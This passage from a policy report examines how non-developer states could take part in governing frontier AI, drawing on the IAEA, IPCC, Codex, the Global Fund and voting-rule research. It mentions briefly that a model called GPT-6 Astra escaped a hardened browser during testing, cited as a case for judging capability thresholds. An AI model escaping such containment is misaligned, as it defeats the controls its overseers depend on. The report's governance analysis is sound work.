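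The panel's mandate also limits it to synthesising existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it takes none of the four threshold decisions.

According to the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, the panel warned in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 that by the time scientists fully understand advanced AI, it may be too late for effective safeguards. This is an argument for setting thresholds before the evidence is complete. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, quotes the panel's finding that countries relying on foreign models may be "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". McNeil objects that the panel recommends no reform that would directly redistribute control over AI's resources. Neither account mentions any proposal for where a threshold should lie or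 who should set it.

### Nominees on the International AI Safety Report

Governments have more influence over who takes part in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and is also chaired by Bengio. For the January 2025 edition, thirty countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of an expert advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD.

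The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the text, and the report makes no policy recommendations. A ministry can therefore nominate someone it trusts and learn early what evidence the report will present, but it cannot require changes to the text. Members of the UN panel do not represent governments, but they are responsible for their own report, so an expert from a small country may have more influence over its text.

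Neither report gives a non-developer state a vote, and yearly reports are of use mainly for setting and revising thresholds.

### What an "advanced in AI plus regions" formula would give

If an AI body copied the IAEA's formula unchanged, most of the near-permanent seats meant for holders of the technology would go to states with no frontier developer. Nuclear technology had spread to many countries by the time the IAEA's Board reached its present size, but AI has only two main frontier states. A list of the ten most advanced states in AI would therefore include eight without a frontier developer, perhaps including Britain, France, Canada and South Korea.

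A narrower version would limit the worldwide designations to the United States and China. Since those two cover North America and the Far East, the body would also designate the most advanced state in each of the other six IAEA regions. It would add 14 elected seats, two for every region except North America, which has no elected seats at the IAEA.

| Seats | IAEA formula copied | Narrower version |
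|---|---|---|
| Most advanced worldwide | 10 | 2 |
| Most advanced in regions not yet covered | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| Elected | 22 | 14 |
| Total | 32 to 38 | 22 |
| Held by the United States and China | 2 | 2 |

Under the narrower version, Canada could never hold a seat, because it has no frontier developer and its region has no elected seats. Letting Canada compete with Western European states for an elected seat would fix this flaw.

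A larger difficulty with both versions is that the United States and China, with only two seats, could not block a two-thirds vote even if they agreed, whereas the IAEA's designated members together can. The two countries would probably demand a veto or extra votes before joining.

Someone would also have to certify which states are advanced. At the IAEA the outgoing Board decides, and the statute does not define "advanced". Iran complained in 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". In 1988 a working group compared six ways of allocating seats, including by population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. Another group, which began work on criteria in 1995, found a fair amount of support for the criteria, but its members could not agree how to weigh them.

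In practice, countries can arrange among themselves which of them counts as "most advanced". Brazil held Latin America's designated seat in 2025–26. In September 2026 it won an elected seat instead, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026), just as Argentina's elected term ended. The designated seat must have passed to another country, presumably Argentina. The switch is unlikely to reflect a change in which country had the more advanced nuclear industry.

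In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggest that a core group of states should handle advanced AI at future summits. Possible criteria for membership include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its expert talent and its regulation. The jurisdiction criterion would favour the United States and China, while the regulation criterion would favour EU members. Other countries would join a separate track on AI's public benefits. Unlike the IAEA's Board of Governors, the core group would have no elected regional seats, so a state that did not meet the criteria would have no part in its discussions.

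The training-computation test that Schwab and colleagues used to sort countries would be the easiest criterion to check, and a secretariat could repeat it every year. Spain similarly proposed in 1982 that the IAEA allot designated seats by verified nuclear generating capacity. The AI test would be less reliable because it would depend on outside estimates or developers' disclosures, and companies can train models in secret. It would still leave sitting members less room to choose themselves for the seats. The founding states would still have to agree on the first list, as a preparatory commission did for the IAEA.

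### Whether regional seats dilute expertise

The United States argued in 1977 that a state's nuclear technology and its financial support for the IAEA should count alongside geography. A similar argument can be made for AI, because deciding whether Astra's escape from a hardened browser met the definition of Critical takes people who understand browsers. A delegate who holds a seat because it is her country's turn may lack that knowledge and simply vote with her region. Adding seats to satisfy every region can also make consensus harder, as American officials warned in the 1980s about a 44-member IAEA Board.

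Bangladesh retorted in 1977 that the United States "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". The IAEA's structure is a more practical answer, because the agency does not rely on its Board for technical skill. Under its statute, the agency puts competence and integrity ahead of geography when hiring staff. Inspectors gather the evidence, and governments then decide how to respond.

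Many of an AI body's decisions would also be judgments about how much risk a country should accept, which expertise cannot settle. State seats therefore make the most sense for setting and revising thresholds and for deciding what happens when a model crosses one, provided the governments holding those seats have staff able to take part in the decisions.

The American argument is stronger for determinations, where the main question is what a system can do. A small group of experts from different regions could make that finding, or advise a board of states that makes it. Either arrangement could work within 27 days, since a body can set its own meeting dates, as the IAEA Board does. The experts would need access to the developer's test results while testing was still under way, and the UN panel's mandate to review existing research does not provide that access.

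## The technical capacity needed to use a seat

A state can hold a seat and attend every meeting without influencing what the body decides. Suppose Kenya sits on a board that is about to set a threshold for cyberattack capability. Its delegate, who also handles spectrum licences and data protection, receives the 300-page draft a week before the meeting. Officials and company scientists in other countries wrote it for readers who already know the tests. The delegate suspects that the proposed level is too high for her country, but she votes for the draft without offering an amendment because nobody in her ministry can tell her whether the evidence supports a lower level.

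The delegate is invented, but her workload is plausible. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. They also found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, so both countries may soon have rules but be unable to check whether companies follow them.

### Who speaks at the IPCC

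The best measurements of this problem come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose 195 member governments approve the summaries of its scientific reports line by line. IPCC chair Jim Skea said in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* that about 60 governments miss every meeting. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) reports that roughly 120 attend and about 40 take an active part in decisions.

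In *Governments*, Hughes counted the interventions from the floor at a session in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010. The ten countries that spoke most often made 64 per cent of them, and the ten that spoke longest took 69 per cent of the speaking time. Her figures imply that seven western European countries made about 38 per cent of all interventions. No African country was in either top ten.

A later count had similar results. In *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) used a specialist news service's reports to count how often each government spoke while the IPCC approved three summaries in 2021 and 2022. The 30 largest delegations made 74 to 80 per cent of the recorded interventions, depending on the summary. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made about a third. The news service does not publish transcripts, so the count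 may miss minor interventions. The count also does not show which interventions succeeded.

A shortage of senior posts does not explain the silence of the others. Skea said in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) that nearly two thirds of the IPCC's Bureau, the elected group that guides its work, came from developing countries by 2024. Hughes puts more weight on knowledge of the process, which delegates gain by attending year after year, but some governments send a different person each time. In developing countries, the IPCC's contact official also tends to work in the weather service, away from the people who negotiate on climate.

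Developing countries' weakness in the IPCC starts well before its meetings. A study by the IPCC found that only half of developing countries' contact offices nominated any authors for its fourth report, against more than 90 per cent in developed countries. An observer told CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* that small governments also struggle to review drafts, because the same few experts may be writing them. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), an IPCC session that month ran on until Sunday evening, but many delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night because they could not change their travel plans.

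IPCC authorship has become more even. Developing countries supplied 31 per cent of authors for the fifth report and 35 per cent for the sixth, according to Climate Home News. For the seventh, IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) puts the share at 51 per cent of 664 authors, including those from economies in transition. Europe has 29 per cent of the authors, Asia 18, Africa 16 and South America 10. But Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that although half of the authors are citizens of countries in the global south, only 42 per cent work at institutions there. Some of the expertise that a country appears to have is therefore at institutions abroad.

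Saudi Arabia made the third-most interventions in Busan, and Brazil, China and India are also among the most active members. Governments outside the traditional centres of climate science can thus become regular participants if they care enough about the outcome and keep funding the work. Most countries with two or three qualified officials cannot participate this way on every subject at once.

### Codex and the countries that depend on it

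The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Its standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules treat them as a benchmark, so they can decide trade disputes.

The countries that rely most on Codex food standards are often the least able to shape them. In Food Safety News' *Codex survey reveals feedback from members* (2024), about 80 per cent of respondents from low- and middle-income countries said they used Codex texts "a great deal" or "quite a bit" as a baseline for food laws and policies, while more than 70 per cent of those from rich countries used them only "somewhat" or "very little". A rich country with its own food laboratories can write its own rule if it dislikes the Codex one. AI thresholds could follow the same pattern, since a country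 with no evaluators would have little choice but to adopt the level the board set.

### What judging a threshold takes

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what a government would need in order to check a developer's determination.

- **Evaluation staff.** A reviewer has to know enough to ask whether a model saw the test material in training, as OpenAI worried Astra had, and to build a different test if the answer is poor.
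- **Access to the model.** Testers need it before release, and preferably in a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.
- **Computing power.** A model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth, so testers must run long tasks repeatedly.
- **Domain experts.** Cyber tests need people who have broken into well-defended systems themselves. For biological weapons, a virologist must judge whether the model's instructions would work. Some of these people will also need security clearance.

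Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety, evaluation and verification. In other words, many governments have an AI office with few staff who could do the work on this list.

### The testing institutes

The UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and India all have a government institute or programme for AI safety, and the EU has its AI Office. All of these except India are rich. The resources of these bodies differ greatly, as shown by the funding that governments announced between 2022 and 2025.

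| Institute | Announced funding |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million in total |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which became its AI safety institute | S$50 million in total |
| US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for 2024 |

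Canada's budget works out at about C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of Britain's. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while Japan's had about 30 people in all. The American figure understates what the US government can do, because the National Security Agency and the national laboratories also have experts who can test models.

Ten governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya, the only African member, joined without a dedicated institute. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran three joint tests in its first year.

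The first was a pilot on Llama 3.1, a model already released by the American company Meta. It tested general knowledge, multilingual ability and the tendency to make up facts about a supplied text. In the second, members gave two released models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages to see whether safeguards worked outside English. Protection was often somewhat weaker in the other languages, and automated grading of the answers still needed human checks. The third, in July 2025, covered how to test AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

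Kenya contributed Kiswahili to the second exercise. If a safeguard works in English but fails in Kiswahili, a Kenyan tester is better placed to find the gap than most people in London or San Francisco. A poorer state can therefore offer something that richer ones need. But all three exercises were mainly about testing methods, and none decided whether an unreleased model had crossed a threshold.

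### Paying for travel

Travel funds are the oldest remedy. The IPCC's fund pays for one delegate from each eligible country. Just Food reported that the Codex Trust Fund began with a target of US$40 million over 12 years and a plan to help 120 developing countries send officials to meetings. According to FAO, it had supported more than 2,300 participants by 2015 and trained over 1,200 people. Spread evenly, the supported participation comes to fewer than two trips per country per year, and Codex has more than a dozen committees.

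Attendance was also easier to measure than influence. An FAO paper records that several delegations complained about a planned study, saying it should analyse the fund's effect on participation as well as report statistics. According to WHO (2015), evaluators reviewed the fund's results in 2014 and 2015 to help governments decide what should follow it. Its successor, launched in 2016, concentrates on building expertise within countries, which suggests that the two agencies no longer thought paying for travel was enough.

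Online meetings cost less than travel but have a similar weakness. Bayer and colleagues found that when the pandemic moved the IPCC's approval sessions online, delegations grew by about one and a half people on average, beyond the growth that would have happened anyway. Larger delegations generally spoke more, but not if they came from countries in time zones far from Europe. In Vanuatu, only eight of one session's 106 negotiating hours fell between nine and five, and the country's delegations, which averaged eight people, said little.

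### A shared advisory office

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which opened in Geneva in 2001, gives poorer countries lawyers for trade disputes. About a dozen rich countries fund it, nearly forty developing countries are members, and the least developed countries can use it without joining. Developing members pay a one-off contribution of roughly $50,000 to $300,000, depending on their income and share of world trade. They get legal advice free and pay 162 to 324 Swiss francs an hour for representation, while the least developed countries pay 40 francs an hour. The Centre has worked on more than 60 disputes, and in busy years it has written around 200 legal opinions.

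The Centre changed outcomes in its early cases. In one, it represented Peru against the European Union, which allowed only one European species of fish to be sold under the name "sardines". Peru won in 2002 because the EU had not based its rule on the Codex standard, and the EU then changed the rule. In 2004 the Centre helped Bangladesh bring the first WTO complaint by a least developed country, against Indian duties on its batteries. India removed the duties within a year, before any panel had ruled.

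An AI version could read a developer's notice and tell forty governments within days what was missing. A ministry with no evaluators could then use a ten-day comment period. The advice would help even more with drafting thresholds, where there is more time. A trade lawyer can usually build a case from documents, but documents alone would limit advisers on AI. Those who see only what OpenAI has written about Astra can point out a weak test without being able to tell whether the conclusion is wrong.

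### Seconded staff

Governments could also lend staff temporarily to other institutions. An evaluator from London could spend a year in Nairobi, or a Kenyan engineer could spend one at the UK institute. The second arrangement probably teaches more, because the engineer would work on unreleased models alongside people who test them every week. Two IPCC working groups tried something similar by attaching junior researchers to author teams. These "chapter scientists" helped the authors while learning to assess evidence.

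A seconded engineer may not go home. Tandon found that 28 of the 59 IPCC authors working in the UK were citizens of other countries, including Kenya. AI companies pay far more than climate institutes, so a ministry that trains a good evaluator may lose them to a company like Anthropic. Governments can require people to return for a fixed period, but one or two secondments will not give a country a lasting team.

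### A pooled institute and what it would cost

Non-developer states could instead set up a joint evaluation institute that employs its own testers. This goes further than the proposal by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who call for countries to coordinate their evaluations and share tools and methods with those that lack them.

Britain's figures give a rough estimate of what the pooled institute would cost. A budget of £66 million and 100 technical staff work out to £660,000 per technical employee, including support staff and other costs. At that rate, an institute with 40 technical employees would cost about £26 million a year. That would allow ten each for cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, for the behaviour of autonomous agents, and for running the test systems. If 40 states split the bill equally, each could draw on the work of all 40 employees for about £660,000 a year, the cost of one.

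Many members still could not afford an equal share. If the ten richest paid 80 per cent, they would each contribute about £2.1 million a year and the other thirty about £176,000 each. The estimate could be too high, because the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and also funds outside research, or too low, because the UK institute has privileged access to public supercomputers. Even at twice the estimate, the shared institute would cost less than Britain spends on its own institute.

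Money would not secure access to models. Even the UK institute could test Anthropic's Mythos early only because the company allowed it. A pooled institute that had to wait for public release would test models too late for a determination, however good its staff.

### Whether aid buys deference

Frontier states are an obvious source of money for this capacity, but critics can reasonably suspect that they would expect something in return. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average when the country took a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, with the largest increase in years when the Council mattered most. The result does not show how many votes changed, but a government that expects to lose aid by opposing a donor may vote the donor's way without being asked.

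The sardine case suggests the opposite. Seven of the nine rich countries that founded the Advisory Centre were EU members, and its lawyers beat the EU in one of their first cases. The donors could not choose the Centre's clients or arguments, and part of their money went into an endowment, which they could not withhold after a defeat. But the case was an easy test of their tolerance, because a government has very little at stake in a ruling on tinned fish, far less than it could have in one that delays its leading AI company by a month.

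A pooled institute should therefore take its core budget from non-developer states, which the estimate suggests could afford it, and accept money from the US or China only through a fund with no conditions. Dependence on developers is harder to remove. If access is voluntary, a company can cut off an institute that publishes an awkward finding, and the institute's staff will know this when they write. The enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office partly solve this problem, because a company that wants to sell in Europe cannot treat a request for access as optional. Smaller markets would have to demand access together.

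## Constituency boards and delegation to regional bodies

The United Nations has 191 members besides the United States and China. If each had its own seat on an AI board, the members could hardly negotiate the wording of a threshold, and many would struggle to send anyone who understood the evidence. States can instead share seats, either by forming a constituency with one seat and one spokesperson on a particular board, or by authorising an existing organisation, such as the African Union, to speak for them.

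### The Global Fund's two groups

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has used constituencies since 2002. It raises money from governments and private donors and pays for health programmes in poorer countries. Its Board sets strategy and approves grants. Under the amended bylaws (Global Fund, 2022), the Board has 20 voting members in two groups of ten.

| Group | Government seats | Other seats |
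|---|---|---|
| Donors | 8 | Private sector (1), private foundations (1) |
| Implementers (those who receive the money and run the programmes) | 7 | NGOs from developed countries (1), NGOs from developing countries (1), people living with the diseases (1) |

The seven seats for implementer governments represent the six regions of the World Health Organization, with two for Africa. Donor seats depend on contributions. Britain, France and Germany each have their own, and a new government donor joins a voting constituency after it has given more than a set amount in two consecutive funding rounds, according to a Global Fund paper on donor seats. *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* (2016) calculated that the United States had 5 per cent of all votes, while Burundi, which shared a seat with 19 other countries, had in effect 0.25 per cent.

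The Board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion then needs two thirds of those present in each group. With everyone present, that means seven of the ten votes in each group, so any four members of either group can block a motion. The three NGO and community members can block one if a single implementer government joins them. The Board cannot do business unless a majority of each group attends.

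Implementers have won disputes under this rule when donors disagreed among themselves. In November 2004 the United States wanted to postpone a fifth round of grants because it thought money was short. Developing countries and NGOs pressed to go ahead, and the Board launched the round. The launch also needed the support of two thirds of the donor group, so most donors must have accepted it. Under this rule, implementers cannot overrule a united donor group.

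The founders of GCERF, a Geneva fund that pays for work against violent extremism, envisaged separate majorities among donors and recipients, but the fund did not keep this rule. Its secretariat proposed to start with a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity" (*Governance Documents Part 1*, 2015).

### How a constituency works

The 22 countries in the Global Fund's constituency for Eastern and Southern Africa share one Board member and one alternate, who stands in when the member is absent. In November 2026 the member was South Africa's deputy health minister and the alternate was the top civil servant in Tanzania's health ministry, according to the Global Fund's *Members* page. Members normally serve for two years.

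Each Global Fund constituency decides how to choose its representatives. *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (Morrow Sodali, 2024), a draft evaluation, found that some constituencies rotate the seat between countries and some always give it to the same one. Others hold an open call or ask national committees for candidates. The representatives are not always government officials, and both of the current ones for Latin America and the Caribbean are independent consultants. They may know far more about tuberculosis than a diplomat, but they cannot make commitments on behalf of any government.

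Agreeing a position takes several weeks. Board committees aim to meet six weeks before the Board does, and their recommendations should reach the constituencies a week later. A coordinator called a focal point then circulates the papers and collects comments. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *CFP ToR Job Description 2026* (2026) describes this as the delegation's only paid post. Some constituencies also have working groups that follow each Board committee. The member presents the agreed position at the meeting, often by reading out a prepared statement.

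A prepared statement keeps a representative from improvising on behalf of the 22 countries, but it also leaves her little room to bargain. Morrow Sodali found that open discussion had moved to retreats and other informal gatherings because Board meetings consisted largely of statements.

Members have few reliable ways to hold their representative to account. Some constituencies review the representative's performance every year, but many do not. Constituencies' written rules range from one page to more than 60, and some constituencies had not updated theirs since at least 2017. The Fund's bylaws contain no recall procedure, so a dissatisfied country may have to wait for the term to end. Similarly, countries that share a director at the International Monetary Fund cannot dismiss the director mid-term. The director must also cast all their votes the same way, so a country that disagrees with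 its partners cannot have its votes counted separately.

### How implementer constituencies have performed

Morrow Sodali surveyed 128 people involved in the Fund's governance and interviewed 49. Scores for each statement could range from –2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). "My constituency effectively contributes and participates in Board meetings" scored highest, at 1.31, but respondents were judging their own constituencies. The statement that members put the Fund's interests above those of their constituencies scored lowest, at 0.07. The Fund's staff gave it a lower score than Board members did (–0.73 against 0.18).

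Consultation within constituencies was patchy. Constituency representatives gave open communication a score of only 0.53, and one respondent said discussion happened only before Board meetings, "often under pressure for time". Donors prepared more thoroughly than implementers. Their constituencies usually had teams to read and summarise the papers, and their members often sat on the Board as part of their job, whereas many implementers did so on top of another job. Some participants thought implementers spoke less as a result, although both groups told the consultants they could take part in decisions effectively.

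High turnover makes preparation harder. Only 38 per cent of the members and alternates who attended the April 2015 Board meeting also attended in November 2016, according to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Governance Review* (2017). That figure covers both donors and implementers. A new member from a ministry with one adviser will probably need longer to catch up than one who inherits a team of advisers in Berlin.

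None of this measures influence on decisions. Evidence of influence could come from the committees, which discuss a policy before it reaches the Board. Dr Djalo, who spent five years on the Strategy Committee, told Aidspan, which publishes a newsletter about the Fund, that the work let countries in West and Central Africa shape decisions early. She is describing her own achievement, so her account needs support from cases in which a policy changed.

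A dispute over seats, which the African governments lost, offers clearer evidence. *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two constituencies south of the Sahara receive 71 per cent of the Fund's allocations but have 10 per cent of its votes. African governments sought a third seat in 2014 and again in 2023–24, but the second attempt never reached a formal Board discussion. Donors and civil society groups worried about the Board's balance and suggested that African governments make better use of their existing seats. Nalugala and colleagues support the third seat and reply that adding it and better supporting the existing members would reinforce each other.

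The African Constituencies, in their appeal for more seats, explain why it is difficult for one member to speak for 22 countries. When the Board discusses how to influence the market for medicines, South Africa wants to make more of its own. South Sudan has almost no pharmaceutical industry and is still trying to persuade the Fund to trust its health ministry with grants. The member can mention both concerns in one statement, but has to choose between them if the Board has time or money for only one.

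Poorer countries might do better without constituencies. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* (2025) compared seats on the boards of health partnerships with voting at the World Health Organization (WHO), where each country has one vote. Low- and middle-income countries seemed to have less say on the partnership boards. The comparison covers only formal representation, and donors can also steer the WHO by earmarking their contributions.

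### What Gavi and the Pandemic Fund do differently

Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, gives vaccine makers votes on its board. The board it formed in 2008 had five seats for donor governments, five for developing-country governments, and one each for vaccine makers in rich countries and in developing countries. Research institutes, civil society, the Gates Foundation and three international agencies also had seats. The other nine voting members, a third of the total, were individuals who represented no constituency. Gavi counts all the votes together, so a decision does not need separate majorities of donors and recipients.

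The independent members partly solve the problem of prepared statements, since they have no constituency to consult. The industry seats would be riskier on an AI board, because a developer's engineer who could answer technical questions on the spot would also vote on how strictly to regulate her employer. She could instead attend without a vote, as the WHO's representative does at Global Fund Board meetings.

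The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its board began with 21 votes: nine for contributing governments, nine for governments eligible for funding, two for civil society and one for foundations. The fund calls recipient governments "co-investors" because it expects them to spend their own money on the projects too, so, unlike the Global Fund, it gave them as many seats as donor governments. Non-developer states that paid for a shared evaluation institute could likewise claim to be co-investors in AI safety.

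Several people interviewed for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (2025) said the balance of constituencies on some of the larger boards made decisions slow and inefficient.

### Why a board that restricts companies is different

All three boards distribute money that donors have chosen to give, whereas an AI board would restrict what American and Chinese companies do. When the Global Fund's Board cannot agree on a grant, the money is not spent, so the power to block a decision protects donors. On an AI board, that power would mainly protect the frontier states, because if the board cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nothing obliges the developer to wait, the company releases the model.

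Non-developer states could benefit from a deadlock only if the rules barred release until the board approved it. The Global Fund deliberately sets different rules for paying and refusing grants when its board decides without meeting. Four objections from either donors or implementers stop a proposal to pay a grant, but stopping a proposal to refuse one takes four objections from each group. Implementers therefore cannot save a grant without the support of four donors. An AI board could apply the same asymmetry to release, making approval easy to block and delay hard to block. Washington would resist this far more than donors resist sharing control of an aid budget.

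Donors and implementers also need each other. A donor that wants fewer malaria deaths in Mozambique depends on clinics there, and it can give less in the next funding round if it dislikes the Board's decisions. OpenAI needs nothing comparable from Mozambique to train a model. Some non-developer states have something developers want, such as a large market or electricity for data centres, but few small countries do.

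The Global Fund's timetable would not suit determinations either. Its constituencies should have five weeks to consider a committee's recommendation, but OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model. More than 200 delegates also attended the Fund's Board meetings in 2017, which is too many people to trust with the details of a cyberattack. A constituency could instead give its member standing instructions, such as to support a delay whenever nobody outside the company has tested the safeguards. The normal consultation would be fast enough for setting and revising thresholds.

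### Speaking through an existing organisation

States that delegate their voice to a regional organisation do not need to build a new constituency, but they must still agree on a mandate that defines which subjects the organisation may speak on, instructions that set how far its negotiator may depart from the agreed position, and a way to withdraw the authority.

The European Union has the firmest arrangement. It joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1991, and on subjects where EU law gives it authority, it casts one vote for each of its member states, now 27, and they cast none themselves. Before each meeting, the EU declares whether it or its member states will vote on each item, which prevents double voting. This works because the member states have already transferred authority over those subjects to the EU. The AI Act would give the EU a similar claim over much of what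 an AI board would decide.

The African Union has 55 members and no comparable power over them. When it tried to negotiate for all of them on reform of the UN Security Council, the instructions they set were too rigid. In March 2005 its members agreed to demand at least two permanent African seats with a veto. In July African foreign ministers worked out a compromise in London with Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which were also seeking permanent seats but would not insist on the veto. African heads of state rejected it ten days later, and the Council has not grown since. The AU has held its own seat at the G20 since 2023, but the head of state who chairs the AU and speaks for it there changes every year.

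Caribbean states gave their negotiators more freedom but kept the right to refuse the result. In 1997 the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) set up a joint office for trade talks, and ten years later that office concluded an agreement with the EU. Guyana won a concession by refusing to sign with the others in October 2008. It signed five days later, after the parties added a declaration promising a full review every five years. When member states keep this right, the other side cannot be sure the region will honour what its negotiators have agreed.

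The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus, so one member can block a joint position. In July 2012, its foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years. Vietnam and the Philippines wanted the statement to mention their disputes with China in the South China Sea, but Cambodia, the chair, which had close ties to Beijing, refused. A state with frontier AI developers would need similarly close ties with only one ASEAN member to prevent a joint position on AI.

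The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", so China, a frontier state, helps write its positions. The group may be useful in debates about funding or training, but it could not credibly represent non-developer states in a decision about a Chinese model.

Developing countries in the Group of 77 also have diverging interests. At the climate talks in Katowice in December 2018, the Maldives, speaking for small island states, wanted governments to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, also members of the group, blocked the word together with the United States and Russia. No single chair could have spoken for all three members, but the small island states could still present their position because they had formed their own alliance in 1990.

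AI could divide the same countries. The United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in May 2025, and OpenAI plans to run part of it. If a board delays an American model, the Emirates may lose business. An island with no data centre could use a month's delay to protect its only hospital and its only port. Any position the two could agree on would probably be too vague to guide their representative's vote on the delay.

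### Twelve seats for 191 states

Suppose an AI board reserves 12 seats for non-developer states. The UN's five regional groups are a convenient starting point because they already have an agreed place for Israel, whose position has held up the IAEA's own list of regions. The board could award the seats one at a time, each to the region that would have the most states per seat after receiving it. Without the United States and China, this gives:

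| Regional group | States | Seats | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 53 | 3 | 17.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 16.5 |
| Western Europe and others | 28 | 2 | 14.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 23.0 |
| Total | 191 | 12 | 15.9 |

Africa narrowly receives the last seat. With four seats it has 13.5 states per seat, while Asia and the Pacific would have 13.25 with four, so the result would reverse if two African states stayed out. If only about 150 states joined, the board would repeat the calculation with those members, and each seat would represent 12 or 13 of them on average.

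Allocating seats by number of states favours regions with many small states. Asia and the Pacific has about half the people who live outside the United States and China, but it gets a quarter of the seats. If the board applied the same rule to population, Asia and the Pacific would get seven seats and Eastern Europe would get none.

States within each region would then form their own constituencies, with at least ten members each. In Asia and the Pacific, 14 small island and Pacific states could take one seat. The 19 states of western and central Asia, including the Gulf monarchies, could take another, leaving 20 in the south and east. The islands would no longer depend on a spokesperson from Abu Dhabi. But the third group would include India and Pakistan as well as North and South Korea, and it would have to find one position for all its members.

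Three further rules would limit the damage from such combinations. A board member would have to report both the group's position and any state's dissent to the board. A state could move to another constituency in its region every two years, provided the one it left still had ten states. Two thirds of a constituency's states could recall their board member at any time, which the Global Fund's bylaws do not provide for.

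Regional organisations could still coordinate several seats. The African Union could prepare one position for all four African members. EU countries make up 15 of the 28 states in the Western European group, so they could probably fill both of its seats by voting together, leaving Canada, Australia and Britain without one. Limiting EU member states to one of the two seats would prevent that.

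## Voting rules: weighted votes, double majorities and regional chambers

The voting rule can determine whether non-developer states control an AI board or have no power on it, even when they hold most of the seats. Suppose a board consists of the United States, China and twelve states with no frontier developers. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, the twelve can pass any measure they agree on. If votes are instead proportional to computing power, the United States, with about 75 per cent of it, can pass any measure alone, and the twelve cannot block it.

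### Decision costs and exploitation costs

International organisations use many rules between these extremes. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the main ones unsatisfactory, because it is hard to design a rule that both lets members decide efficiently and protects their legitimate interests. A higher required majority raises decision costs, because more states must agree, but lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states (Posner and Sykes, quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). On the board of fourteen, a simple majority of eight can impose a decision on the other six. If the rule requires twelve votes, the majority can override only two members, but any three can hold out for concessions.

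James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument in 1962. As Dougherty et al. summarise it, the best voting rule minimises the combined burden of bargaining and of decisions imposed on those who oppose them, so unanimity would be best if reaching agreement took no time or effort. For AI, this favours a low majority requirement for determinations, which leave little time for bargaining, and allows a higher one for setting thresholds.

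Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a solution. A state that cares strongly about a question can buy extra votes on it, but the total price is the square of the number of votes, so one vote requires one credit and three require nine. Paying in money would favour rich states, but an AI board could instead give every state the same number of credits. A small island could save its credits for the threshold that affects it most. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

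Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, examined the more usual ways of recognising that states are unequal. Forethought's outline of his article lists three:

- weighted votes, often with a minimum number for every member;
- special majorities, including separate majorities in several blocs;
- selective representation on the executive body, through permanent seats or seats reserved for particular blocs.

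Organisations often combine these voting rules. When the International Fund for Agricultural Development began in the 1970s, it divided its votes equally among rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. Judging by Zamora's figures for the initial pledges, the other developing countries supplied less than 1 per cent of the money. The African Development Fund, created in 1973, also split its votes equally between African members and rich donors. Zamora suggests that the donors accepted this partly because the fund would have little effect on their own economies. The United States could not expect so little effect from a board with the power to delay an American AI model.

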